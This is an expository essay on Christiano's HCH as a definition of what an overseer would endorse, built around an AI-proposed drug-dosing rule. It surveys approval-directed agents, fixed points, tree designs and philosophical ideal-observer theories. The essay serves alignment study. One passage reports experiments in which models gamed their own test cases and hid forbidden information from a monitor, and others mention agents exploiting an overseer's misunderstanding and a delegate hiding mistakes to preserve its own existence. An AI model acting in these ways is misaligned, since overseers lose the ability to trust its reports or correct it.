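# HCH as a Formal Definition of What an Overseer Would Endorse

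## Why a person's present approval cannot settle the use of an unfamiliar method

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of this work relies on an overseer, a person who must approve a system's actions and methods. This works reasonably well while she can understand what she is judging. But when a system proposes a method that no human yet understands, her approval no longer shows that anyone has checked it. HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of copies of one person who help each other answer a question, is one attempt to solve this problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it as a precise stand-in for the person's enlightened judgment, building on his work on AI systems that act on approval.

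### An agent that acts on approval

Christiano described such a system in December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay available on Arbital, a reference site for alignment. In the essay, a human named Hugh oversees an AI agent named Arthur. For each action a open to it, Arthur estimates R(a), the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give the action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome, such as a large profit, regardless of what anyone thinks of the action. Christiano thought that errors in an approval-directed design would do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may end up working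 against its users.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would answer a hypothetical question, so Hugh never has to rate anything. Christiano's question is roughly how good Hugh would judge action a to be if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. Actual approval is what the overseer says now, with the time and understanding she has, while idealized approval is what she would say under specified better conditions for judging. Arthur acts on idealized approval, though the idealization is mild.

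Under this design, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decisions can be. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur should make good moves but instead makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Arthur finds a sacrifice that wins the game much later, but Hugh still sees only a lost piece after his few hours, Arthur will not play the sacrifice.

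The cap can be raised. Hugh can (hypothetically) think for far longer than would be practical in real life, with computers, assistants and hindsight to help him. He can also judge in finer detail, for instance by rating how a chess program explores the tree of possible moves instead of rating the move it chooses. And judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents with an overseer's forecasts of how useful each step will be, relies on this when it lets the overseer approve steps in plans that she could not have completed herself. But she still has to be able to see why a step helps, and she cannot do that when the method is unfamiliar.

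### A dosing rule that no doctor can follow

The result of a chess game eventually shows who was right, but most decisions have no outcome that shows this as clearly. Suppose an AI system offers a hospital a new rule for dosing a blood-thinning drug. The hospital has tried the rule on 600 patients, who did better on average than patients on the usual doses. The AI system has also supplied a 3,000-page justification that no doctor can follow. The overseer is the senior doctor who must decide whether the hospital adopts the rule.

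Her endorsement is her judgment that the rule is acceptable to use, and it does not affect whether the rule gives patients the right doses. A sound rule is one that will keep giving good doses to the patients the hospital will treat, including kinds of patient who were not among the first 600. She may endorse or refuse either a sound rule or an unsound one, which gives four cases.

If she endorses a sound rule, patients get better treatment, and if she refuses an unsound one, the hospital loses little more than the effort of a trial. Refusing a sound rule leaves every later patient on the old doses, and some of them will have bleeds or clots they would otherwise have avoided. Nobody can identify these patients afterwards, so the harm is easy to overlook. Endorsing an unsound rule harms people who would have been safe, and the harm can continue for a long time once staff stop working out doses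 themselves. Other hospitals may also copy the rule because she endorsed it.

How sure she needs to be before endorsing the rule depends on the gain B from using a sound rule and the loss L from using an unsound one. If p is her probability that the rule is sound, endorsing it beats refusing it when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p is greater than L/(B + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, she needs to be more than 90 percent sure.

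Whether a method turns out well therefore doesn't settle whether an overseer was reasonable to endorse it. An endorsement worth acting on has to account for both the evidence she had and the stakes. Christiano's essay gives an example of ratings that ignore this. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing has a 99 percent chance of being rated 1. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to rate highly only what was best given the information Arthur had, or to rate a wrong crossing far below needless caution, and probably to do both.

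### What the doctor's yes is worth today

If we ask the doctor what she thinks of the rule, her answer will depend a good deal on how it was presented to her. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and label, and trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. These tasks are much smaller than judging a 3,000-page argument, but there is no obvious reason for the effect to shrink as the material gets harder to check. The same doctor might well approve the rule after reading a fluent summary and reject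 it after an afternoon with the raw trial data, even though the rule had not changed.

A person may approve of a response just because it is long. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that reward models trained on people's ratings of AI responses tend to favor longer responses. They suggest that raters who struggle to evaluate the content may assume that longer is better. More generally, they cite psychological research in which people make decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection.

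The problem gets worse for an AI system that seeks approval. Christiano observed that Hugh might rate some actions highly precisely because he does not understand them, and that an agent trying to maximize his ratings might find and take those actions. He therefore distinguished reported approval from real approval. The doctor's signature on a form is reported approval, but whether she really approves depends on what she would think if she understood what she was signing.

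### Two simple policies

She could avoid the question with a rule of thumb, such as refusing whatever she does not understand. This would protect patients from unsound rules, but she would also give up every sound rule whose reasons are beyond her. The standard example of such a loss is the 37th move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who came to see it as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their own method, which rewards only steps that make sense to the overseer, would have great difficulty producing that move, if it could produce it at all. They accept this loss for the sake of safety in future systems with greatly superhuman abilities, but in January 2025 they advised against accepting it for the systems of the day.

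The loss from rejecting unfamiliar methods also grows with time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes the general argument that as AI systems become more capable, people who avoid deferring to them fall behind on more and more decisions, until avoiding it is no longer feasible. On this view, a hospital that turns down every method its doctors cannot follow would eventually turn down most of the good ones.

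United States law does not prohibit medical software outright when a doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendations. A statute of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, is that the maker must intend the software to let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that fails this condition remains subject to regulation as a device. The dosing rule would almost certainly fail it. The law therefore calls for a different kind of scrutiny when the doctor lacks this understanding, but that leaves open what the scrutiny should consist of.

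The other simple policy is to approve on results alone. It has more merit than people worried about AI sometimes allow, but good results can miss a rare and serious flaw. Doctors used anesthetics for generations with no agreed account of how they work, and careful trials are a large part of why patients can trust their medicines. Suppose, though, that the rule might have a flaw that gives a dangerous overdose to one patient in a thousand. If it does, the chance that none of the first 600 patients gets an overdose is about 55 percent (0.999^600). Better average outcomes don't rule out the flaw, since most patients would do well under the flawed rule too. If the doctor began by thinking a sound rule and a rule with this flaw equally likely, a trial without a single overdose should raise her confidence that the rule is sound from 50 percent to about 65. That is well below the 90 percent she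 needs if the loss from using a flawed rule would be nine times the gain from using a sound one. In a hospital system that treats 20,000 such patients a year, the flaw would cause about 20 overdoses a year.

A bigger trial, with 6,000 patients, would reduce the chance of missing this particular flaw to about a quarter of one percent. But a trial of any size can detect only the harms that its designers thought to measure, and only during the period they measured. If the AI system searched for the rule with the fewest bleeds in the first thirty days, it may have found one that delays them until day forty.

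Two experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show the same gap between measured results and what people wanted, in purpose-built settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its total reward over all the steps, the model's measured score rose, but it performed poorly on separate, high-quality tests. It had learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, so trivial code would pass, and a person checking the tests one at a time would have found no errors.

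The other experiment bears more directly on endorsement. A model decided on simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor watched its notes for any mention of nationality. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the notes in a form the monitor missed, and it then scored perfectly. The overseers had meant to forbid this method, but further results would never have revealed its use, because the score rewarded accuracy and the decisions were accurate. An unreadable dosing rule could likewise get its good averages in a way the doctor would never accept, such as by treating a small group of patients worse to benefit a large one, and someone who approves the rule on results alone is no longer checking for this.

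### Approval on reflection

Both policies leave out the judgment worth having, which is what the doctor would say if she could properly understand the rule and the reasons for it. Shah and colleagues describe a similar goal for amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI systems. They want human feedback to be as good as if the human understood all of the reasons behind an output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. This is clear enough as an aim, but it leaves almost everything open as a definition. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some of a system's reasons may be impossible to put succinctly into words, because they lie in statistical patterns across a great deal of data. It is not obvious what it would mean for a human to understand those reasons.

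It is just as hard to decide how long the person should have to think. The few hours in Christiano's question are too short for the doctor to judge the dosing rule, because reading its justification once takes 100 hours at two minutes a page, and one reading is far from enough to understand it. Christiano chose a short period because someone who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities. She might care less about the real world, or become convinced that she is living in a simulation, and he worried that her answer would then surprise the person she was when she began. With a thousand years the doctor might be able to judge the rule, but the hospital would have some reason to doubt that the judgment was still hers.

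Help from others could shorten the work. Shah and colleagues imagine a legal contract of several thousand pages and a second AI that looks for flaws in it, so a human only has to check the few lines where that AI claims to have found one. In a sequel, Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano has Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals. But a doctor who sees no flaw in the lines she is shown has learned only that the helper found none or showed her none. Her verdict now depends on who the helpers are and why she should believe them.

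So "she would endorse it on reflection" does not yet pick out one answer, because the answer can depend on how she reflects. The doctor might refuse the rule if she had a week and two trusted colleagues to help her, but adopt it if she had a decade and a thousand assistants. An AI system that is supposed to predict her considered verdict needs to know which conditions to assume, and so does anyone checking the prediction. Those conditions include how long she thinks, what help she has, and how far the thinking may change her before the answer stops being hers.

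## What HCH is and how it becomes a test of approval

HCH specifies the overseer's help by letting her consult only copies of herself. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which Christiano first posted on 29 January 2016, starts with Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano said this stand-in for enlightened judgment had plenty of problems, but that he knew of nothing better.

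In the hospital example, the senior doctor takes Hugh's place, and each copy of her is a node. A node receives one question, has a limited time to work on it, may send its own questions to further nodes, and then writes an answer. Every node starts as the same doctor in the same state of mind, with no memory of what other nodes did, so nodes differ only in the messages they read.

Replies arrive at once. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, describes this as freezing time for a person until the copies below her have finished. Without the freeze, the whole tree would have to finish within the top node's own time. That would defeat the purpose of asking, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out. (Ought is a research organization that has run experiments on splitting questions among many people.)

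### The definition as an equation

Suppose a table T lists an answer to every question that anyone might put to the machine. Give the doctor a question q, let her look up whatever she likes in T until her time runs out, and record what she answers. Doing this for every possible q produces a second table, F(T). The function F represents the doctor, with all her knowledge and habits, since it turns the answers she can consult into the answers she would give. HCH is a table that F leaves unchanged:

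F(T) = T

In other words, the answers she can look up are the same answers she would give. Mathematicians call such a T a fixed point of F. The doctor's answer depends on the replies she looked up, which depend on the replies her copies looked up, and so on. These dependencies form a tree, although the equation doesn't mention one.

### Trees with a bottom level

The simplest case is a tree of finite depth. Let T₀ be the table of answers the doctor gives with no machine. A doctor who can consult T₀ produces T₁ = F(T₀), a doctor who can consult T₁ produces T₂ = F(T₁), and in general Tₙ₊₁ = F(Tₙ). If her answer depends only on her question and the replies she gets, each table determines the next, so once T₀ is fixed at the lowest nodes, a tree of any given depth has exactly one answer to each question.

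Tₙ need not be a fixed point, since one more level might change some answers. We can avoid this by including the remaining depth in each question. A node whose question is numbered 3 may only ask questions numbered 2, and a node whose question is numbered 0 may ask nothing. For questions numbered this way, F has exactly one fixed point, because the answers at 0 determine those at 1, which determine those at 2, and so on.

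A tree can also stop without numbers if the person asks sensible questions. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, wondered how the recursion could ever end, since if Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of him must do the same. A commenter called Vaniver replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If he passes on every question unchanged, the recursion never ends and no work gets done. But he can answer the questions he is able to and split up the ones that are too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would let him prove it, and ask for each one separately. The copy working on the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and the copy who gets one of those might prove it directly. A copy who gets stuck can report that he made no progress.

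Kennaway restated the condition as a rule that Hugh may only ask questions smaller than his own in some well-ordered sense. He still doubted that this gained much, because the machine would then give the answer Hugh would have reached by himself, only faster. But a tree of nodes that each have an hour to think can do a thousand hours of work, which no single node could do alone.

### Trees without a bottom level

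If nothing forces the questions to get smaller, the equation may have many solutions or none. Suppose the doctor, when asked whether the dosing rule is sound, always asks her copy the same question and repeats the reply. Then F(T) contains the same answer to this question as T. A table with "yes" and a table with "no" both solve the equation, and neither answer depends on whether the rule is sound.

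Now suppose she always contradicts her copy. If T contains "yes", F(T) contains "no", and if T contains "no", F(T) contains "yes", so no table with a definite answer to this question can solve the equation. A finite tree of such doctors gives an answer, but the answer flips each time we add a level.

Random answers remove this second problem. Let p be the probability that the table gives "yes". A doctor who contradicts her copy then answers "yes" with probability 1 − p, so the equation becomes p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same device for computer programs. Its oracle answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that can consult the oracle. Such a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output something else, so the oracle answers some questions at random. *Epistemology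 of HCH*, a post on the different ways researchers use the idea, reports that Abram Demski later treated HCH as a bounded version of this kind of oracle.

A solution in random answers always exists if there are finitely many possible messages and each node can ask only a limited number of questions. A random table T gives each question a probability for every possible answer. To find the probability that the doctor gives answer a to question q, we list every sequence of queries and replies she might go through before answering. The probability of each sequence is the product of the table's probabilities for the replies she gets and the probabilities of her own choices, such as which question she asks next. Her own probabilities don't depend on the table. Adding up the sequences that end in answer a therefore gives a polynomial in the table's probabilities, so F is continuous, meaning that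 a small change in T makes only a small change in F(T).

The set of random tables is also bounded, includes its own edges, and contains every mixture of two tables. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from such a set to itself has at least one fixed point, so HCH exists in this setting. The theorem doesn't give the number of fixed points or a way to find them.

The equation can easily have several solutions. Suppose the doctor asks three copies whether the rule is sound and goes with the majority. If each copy independently says "yes" with probability p, she says "yes" with probability 3p² − 2p³. This equals p when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, so the equation has three solutions. In a finite tree, the bottom level determines which solution the answers approach. If the lowest nodes say "yes" 60 percent of the time, the figure is about 65 percent one level up and 97 percent five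 levels up. If they say "yes" 40 percent of the time, it falls toward zero. In both cases the top node's answer becomes almost certain as levels are added, even though nobody has read any of the justification.

The commenter cousin_it raised this problem under Christiano's post and worried that some solutions might be very strange, such as a single universal answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH "isn't uniquely defined" when the chain of questions can go on forever, even after we specify the person. He added that anyone who finds a bad solution has to do work to rule it out, and shouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

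This use of Brouwer's theorem no longer works when there are infinitely many possible messages. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's, to prove that a reflective oracle exists. The proof treats each oracle call as a coin flip whose bias depends on the query. The result concerns programs rather than people, and HCH hardly needs it, because a doctor with an hour can read and write only finitely many different messages. Having several solutions is a more serious problem for a test of approval, since the same method could then get both a yes and a no. A tree of fixed depth with a stated bottom level avoids this problem.

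### What someone has to choose

HCH is really a family of trees. Harth writes it with two parameters, the person h and the time t that each copy has to think, but a full specification needs more:

- The person, including whatever training and instructions she gets before she starts. Christiano hoped for good results only from someone "suitably prudent and wise".
- The time per node. Ought assumes 15 minutes. In an earlier definition by Christiano, which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes, each copy has a few days.
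- The branching, which is the number of questions a node may ask.
- The depth, together with what the lowest nodes do. Ought instead sets a budget for the total number of calls. A node decides how much of her budget each copy may spend, and gets back whatever the copy doesn't use. HCH in the unlimited sense is what this approaches as the budget grows without bound.
- The length of a message.
- The tools each node may use. Christiano's earlier definition allows programming, experiments and conversation. Ought sees little difficulty in looking things up on Wikipedia, which changes slowly, but a live conversation with a patient changes with every message, so thousands of copies would get in each other's way.

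"HCH would approve" is therefore incomplete until someone has made these choices, and different choices could lead to different verdicts. The hospital should also make the choices before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, a manager who wants the dosing rule could keep adjusting the tree until the top node approved it.

### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, the version described so far, each node receives one question, gives one answer and then disappears. In strong HCH, nodes can also hold conversations and pass on references to other copies. According to Ought, when a node writes to a copy, she gets back a reply and a pointer, which is a short label for the copy as it was after replying. She can use the pointer to send a follow-up question, or put it in a message so that someone else can. The old states remain available, so she can also ask a different follow-up from the same starting point.

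Suppose a step on page 1,204 of the dosing justification depends on a definition on page 88. In weak HCH, the node checking page 1,204 can ask a new copy to read page 88, but that copy has to start from scratch. In strong HCH, if she has a pointer to the copy who already studied page 88, she can ask that copy what the definition was meant to cover. Pointers can also refer to text, which lets a node pass on a document far longer than she could read.

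In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared what the two forms can compute. He replaced the person with an algorithm that can solve only problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. He then looked for strategies that would let a tree of these algorithms solve harder problems. In his first strategy for weak HCH, the tree imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each node receives the machine's state and everything on its tape, works out one step, and sends the result to a copy as a new question. When the machine has halted, the last copy returns an answer, which the other nodes pass back up the tree. This strategy works as long as the tape's contents fit in a message, so it can solve every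 problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that no node needs to see the whole tape. For example, a node might have to report the machine's state at step 5,000,000. She asks for the state at step 4,999,999 and the symbols at and next to the machine's position on the tape, works out one step, and sends back a short reply. Even an enormous step number takes only a few digits to write, so this strategy covers every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. In strong HCH, pointers allow the tape to have any length, and the tree can solve any problem that some computer program is certain to settle eventually.

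These proofs give lower bounds on what unlimited numbers of flawless nodes could do. One commenter on Hubinger's first post pointed out that the algorithm is a poor model of a person, who cannot multiply a trillion numbers together even though the task takes only polynomial time. The proofs do show that short messages do not, in principle, prevent long computations. But a computation has exact rules for splitting it up, and a doctor's judgment of a dosing rule may not split in the same way.

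### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can run HCH with perfect copies of a person, so Christiano also defined three versions that replace the perfect copies with something real. HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P, and is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. With the earlier notation, and with P[...] for P's prediction of whatever is in the brackets, this is

HCHᴾ = P[F(HCHᴾ)]

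Christiano warned that HCHᴾ is totally different from P[HCH], which is P's prediction of HCH. Computing P[HCH] requires the algorithm to predict what the ideal tree of perfect copies would say, whereas HCHᴾ only requires it to predict what a real doctor would say after consulting the algorithm's own earlier predictions. He expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement. One reason is that a hospital can record the answers of a doctor using the system, but nobody can record the answers of HCH. Harth imagines building HCHᴾ in stages, starting with a model that predicts the unaided person. Each later stage needs its own round of training, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds.

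The second version, max-HCHᴬ, is the output that a reinforcement learning algorithm A produces when it tries to get the highest evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. The third, HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, is a prediction market's forecast of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ. None of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, algorithm or market behind it. Christiano guessed max-HCHᴬ would probably be as capable as its algorithm, while the other two would probably be less capable than the predictor and market behind them. He was unsure whether any of the three would still reflect the person's judgment.

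In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano also warns that max-HCHᴬ differs from an algorithm that maximizes the score HCH itself would assign. That algorithm is close to the approval-directed Arthur, except that HCH rates the actions instead of Hugh after a few hours' thought. Christiano considered it much more likely to choose good actions, but nobody can observe HCH's scores, so conventional methods cannot train a system on them.

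### From answers to a verdict

HCH answers questions, so it can be used as a test of approval by asking it whether to allow a method. For each method m, let q(m) be the question of whether to allow m in stated circumstances. The overseer's idealized approval of m is the top node's answer to q(m), and she endorses m if that answer is yes. If the nodes' answers are partly random, the definition instead gives a probability of yes, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be to count as endorsement.

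q(m) is better worded as "Should the hospital adopt this dosing rule, given its likely benefits and harms?" than as "Is the dosing rule sound?", which leaves out the stakes. A doctor who is only 60 percent sure the rule is sound might say yes to the second question. With the first, if adopting an unsound rule would do nine times as much harm as adopting a sound one would do good, she should say yes only if she is more than 90 percent sure. Any answer other than a clear yes, including "I can't tell", should count as a refusal.

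Treating other answers as refusals also deals with part of a problem that Joe Collman raised about debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge. *Epistemology of HCH* summarizes his argument that a judge who wants to do the most good may ignore the question and reward the most valuable information on offer, such as a cure for a cancer. The same reasoning applies to a node in HCH. If the person at the top node writes a cancer treatment instead of a verdict, the hospital doesn't adopt the rule. But she might also say yes for a reason unrelated to the rule, such as expecting a yes to have a good side effect, and a strict answer format cannot prevent that.

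### A tree for the dosing rule

The 3,000-page justification can be divided among 300 readers who take ten pages each. Above them, 30 nodes each read ten of the readers' reports. Three nodes each read ten reports from that level, and the top node reads the last three. This makes 300 + 30 + 3 + 1 = 334 nodes on four levels.

Suppose each node has an hour and writes a one-page report, except the top node, who gives the verdict. A reader spends 20 minutes on her ten pages, at two minutes a page, and has 40 minutes left to check the reasoning and write. The nodes on the next two levels each read ten of these reports. The top node reads three, each covering a thousand pages of the original. The whole tree uses 334 hours of thought, while one person would need 100 hours just to read the justification once.

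We also have to let every node open any page of the justification by its number. Otherwise, the top node would have to copy a thousand pages into each of her three questions, which she cannot do in an hour. Ought raises the same problem with sorting a list of a million items, which is too long even to hand to the first person. It uses a pointer to the list instead, and page numbers serve as simple pointers here.

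Suppose a reader notices an unstated assumption on page 1,204, that patients' kidneys clear the drug at a normal rate. She can't tell whether this matters, so she puts it in her report. The node above her finds the same assumption in two other reports and writes that a hundred pages of the argument depend on it. One level higher, a node asks a new copy to check the trial data and learns that only 4 of the 600 patients had kidney disease. The top node reads that the argument fails for patients with kidney disease and that the trial provides almost no evidence about them. She refuses the rule as proposed, though she might approve a version that excludes them. The extra check brings the tree to 335 nodes. A serious review would probably need many more, because 334 nodes allow only one pass through the text, with no second opinions.

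### How much a larger tree could do

The dosing tree is far smaller than one that cousin_it and Christiano discussed under his post. Cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that HCH could solve with ten levels, if each person had one day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. That tree has one node at the top, ten on the next level, and a billion on the lowest, or about 1.1 billion in all. At one day each, they would take roughly 3 million person-years. Christiano replied that it depends on the person, but that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

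The total amount of work is certainly large enough. Physicists and mathematicians took about 250 years to get from early calculus to general relativity, and 3 million person-years would cover 12,000 people working for that whole period. The nodes can also work in sequence. A node can wait for one reply before she chooses her next question, and she can pass on what she has learned, so a long series of copies can build on each other's notes.

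Cousin_it was not convinced, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A scientist spends years learning a subject and decades using it, but every copy in this tree begins the day knowing no calculus. If one copy sends another a correct derivation in tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity, the recipient has until evening to learn enough to use it, and the next copy has to start learning again. The copies would have to divide the work into pieces that a newcomer could handle in a day, and they would be newcomers themselves. Cousin_it asked Christiano to describe a typical day for someone at each level of the tree, and nobody in the thread replied.

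## How HCH differs from other ideals of reflection

HCH gives the doctor copies of herself to consult, each much as she is today. Other accounts of idealized judgment usually improve a single judge by giving her more knowledge, more time or a better character. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation defending idealization, describes idealizing as picturing the world, or the people in it, as better than they really are. The accounts differ in who judges, what she knows, how long she thinks, and how she changes in the process.

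### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed the best-known version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. He has no personal stake and no attachment to particular people, reacts consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know which acts are right before reacting to them. The observer is nobody in particular, and he needs no time to think because he already knows all the non-ethical facts.

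Firth's omniscient observer would know how every future patient will do on the new dosing rule. The copies in HCH know only what the doctor knows, plus whatever they can find in the justification and the trial data, so the tree adds thinking but no new evidence from patients. HCH might therefore reasonably approve a rule that later turns out to be unsound, which Firth's observer would never do.

In 1986 Peter Railton replaced this stranger with a better-informed version of the person herself. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her present self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to choose clear fluids instead. Railton sets no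 time limit for the adviser, who is far more knowledgeable and rational than the person being advised.

Railton's adviser judges on behalf of a person who still has ordinary limitations. For example, a fully informed doctor could apply an intricate dosing rule without error but might want the hospital to use a simpler one, because tired staff would misread the intricate one. HCH keeps this feature because its top node has to decide what the actual hospital should do.

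Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). This volition, or CEV, is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had spent longer growing up together. An AI system would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. CEV has no fixed stopping point, and it changes people's character by design, whereas Railton mainly corrects their knowledge and reasoning.

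### Long deliberation as a definition

Before he proposed HCH, Christiano tried to define an AI system's goal through one person's reflection. Nick Bostrom had used the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a process that would find the right values, instead of writing the values down. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offered a precise version of this approach. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes it, we take a mathematical model of one human brain, specify an environment for it, and let it reflect for centuries on what is good. The modeled person then produces a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible future a number for how good it is, and the AI system takes that function as its goal.

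The goal is well defined even if nobody runs this process, just as there is a definite number of primes below 2^(2^100) even though nobody could count them. The hope is that a capable AI system could estimate the result well enough to act on it. To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

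He later explained that he worried an AI system might be able to gain power even if it couldn't reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that a person who has spent centuries in a hypothetical environment would be very unlike anyone alive, so her conclusions might be bad, or at least different from ours.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, tried to avoid both problems in an appendix to its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. There, a person judges only what she can already understand, such as how the next day would go for her and whom she would trust to judge after that. By default she chooses a slightly later version of herself, though she could pick somebody wiser. Each judge chooses the next until one has learned enough to have opinions about the far future. The AI system has to predict these choices, but the people making them live in the world,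 under the AI system's protection. Christiano wanted these people to resemble those who will really exist, partly because an AI system would struggle to predict very alien ones.

In this chain, as in HCH, each person relies on somebody similar to herself. But the last person in the chain has lived through all the changes, and her opinion is the one that counts. In HCH, every copy starts from the doctor's present state of mind, and the answer returns to a copy who has had one hour to think.

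Christiano also noticed that a later delegate in the chain might have a reason to hide early mistakes. If she becomes wise enough to see that something went wrong early on and reports it, the AI system may choose a different future, in which she doesn't exist. A node in weak HCH disappears after one answer, whatever the answer is, so the person in it has much less to gain by hiding a mistake.

### Objections from ethics

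Some of philosophers' objections to the idea of a fully informed judge also apply to HCH. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is unworkable to identify a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed. One difficulty is that she may need to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and no single mind can hold all of that at once. For instance, someone who remembers working as a surgeon cannot also know what it is like to live contentedly without ever having heard of surgery.

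No node in HCH has to hold everything, since each one handles a small part. But someone still has to compare the parts, and in the dosing tree the top node does this from three one-page reports. Reports convey facts much better than experiences. Suppose the rule prevents strokes but causes more bleeds. A copy can pass on a patient's description of losing her speech after a stroke, and the top node will learn from it, but still won't know what that loss is like. HCH therefore avoids overloading any one mind by relying on secondhand knowledge. This seems tolerable for a dosing rule, because doctors already make such trade-offs without having had a stroke. It would be more worrying if the question were which of two unfamiliar ways of life is better.

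Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. Even if a person could absorb all the relevant information, doing so might change her so much that her present self would have no clear reason to defer to the person she became. This is a serious objection to a judge who has reflected for centuries, and probably to CEV as well. If that judge tells the doctor to adopt a rule the doctor finds cruel, the doctor can fairly ask why the opinion of someone so changed should bind her.

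HCH handles this objection better than any of its rivals because the judge at the top is the doctor herself, after one more hour and three more pages of reading. She can still be wrong, and long chains of copies might shift her motives in ways she would not notice, but nobody has altered her before she answers. I would not claim a larger advantage than that, since a judge she recognizes as herself can still reach a conclusion that is alien to her.

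In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what idealization is for. The time doesn't depend on what a watch shows, so we charge the watch's battery to make it more likely to show the time correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we would not have this reason to charge it. Enoch makes the same point against philosophers who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her. If her attitudes do this, it is unclear why improved attitudes should count for more than the ones she has.

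Sobel answered that informed desires are for the options as they really are, whereas a mistaken person wants something other than what she will get. Enoch pressed the objection again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play quite different roles in such theories.

Enoch's objection doesn't apply to much of the dosing question. Whether the rule will cause overdoses doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, so the hospital has reason to improve the doctor's judgment for the same reason people charge a watch, which is to make it more accurate. The objection is stronger when the question is how many bleeds are worth one prevented stroke, because the doctor's values may be the only basis for an answer.

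One reason not to define a sound method as one that HCH approves is that the tree could then never approve an unsound method, however badly it reasoned. In the majority-vote tree described earlier, the top node becomes almost certain even though nobody has read the justification, and we need to be able to call that a mistake. HCH is better understood as defining only what the doctor would endorse.

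### When reasonable procedures disagree

Even if some idealized version of the doctor should decide, there may be many equally good candidates. She could read the trial data before or after the ethical arguments, and the order might affect what she concludes. The candidates might still disagree even if they all had the same complete information, because facts alone do not determine how she should resolve a conflict between two things she values.

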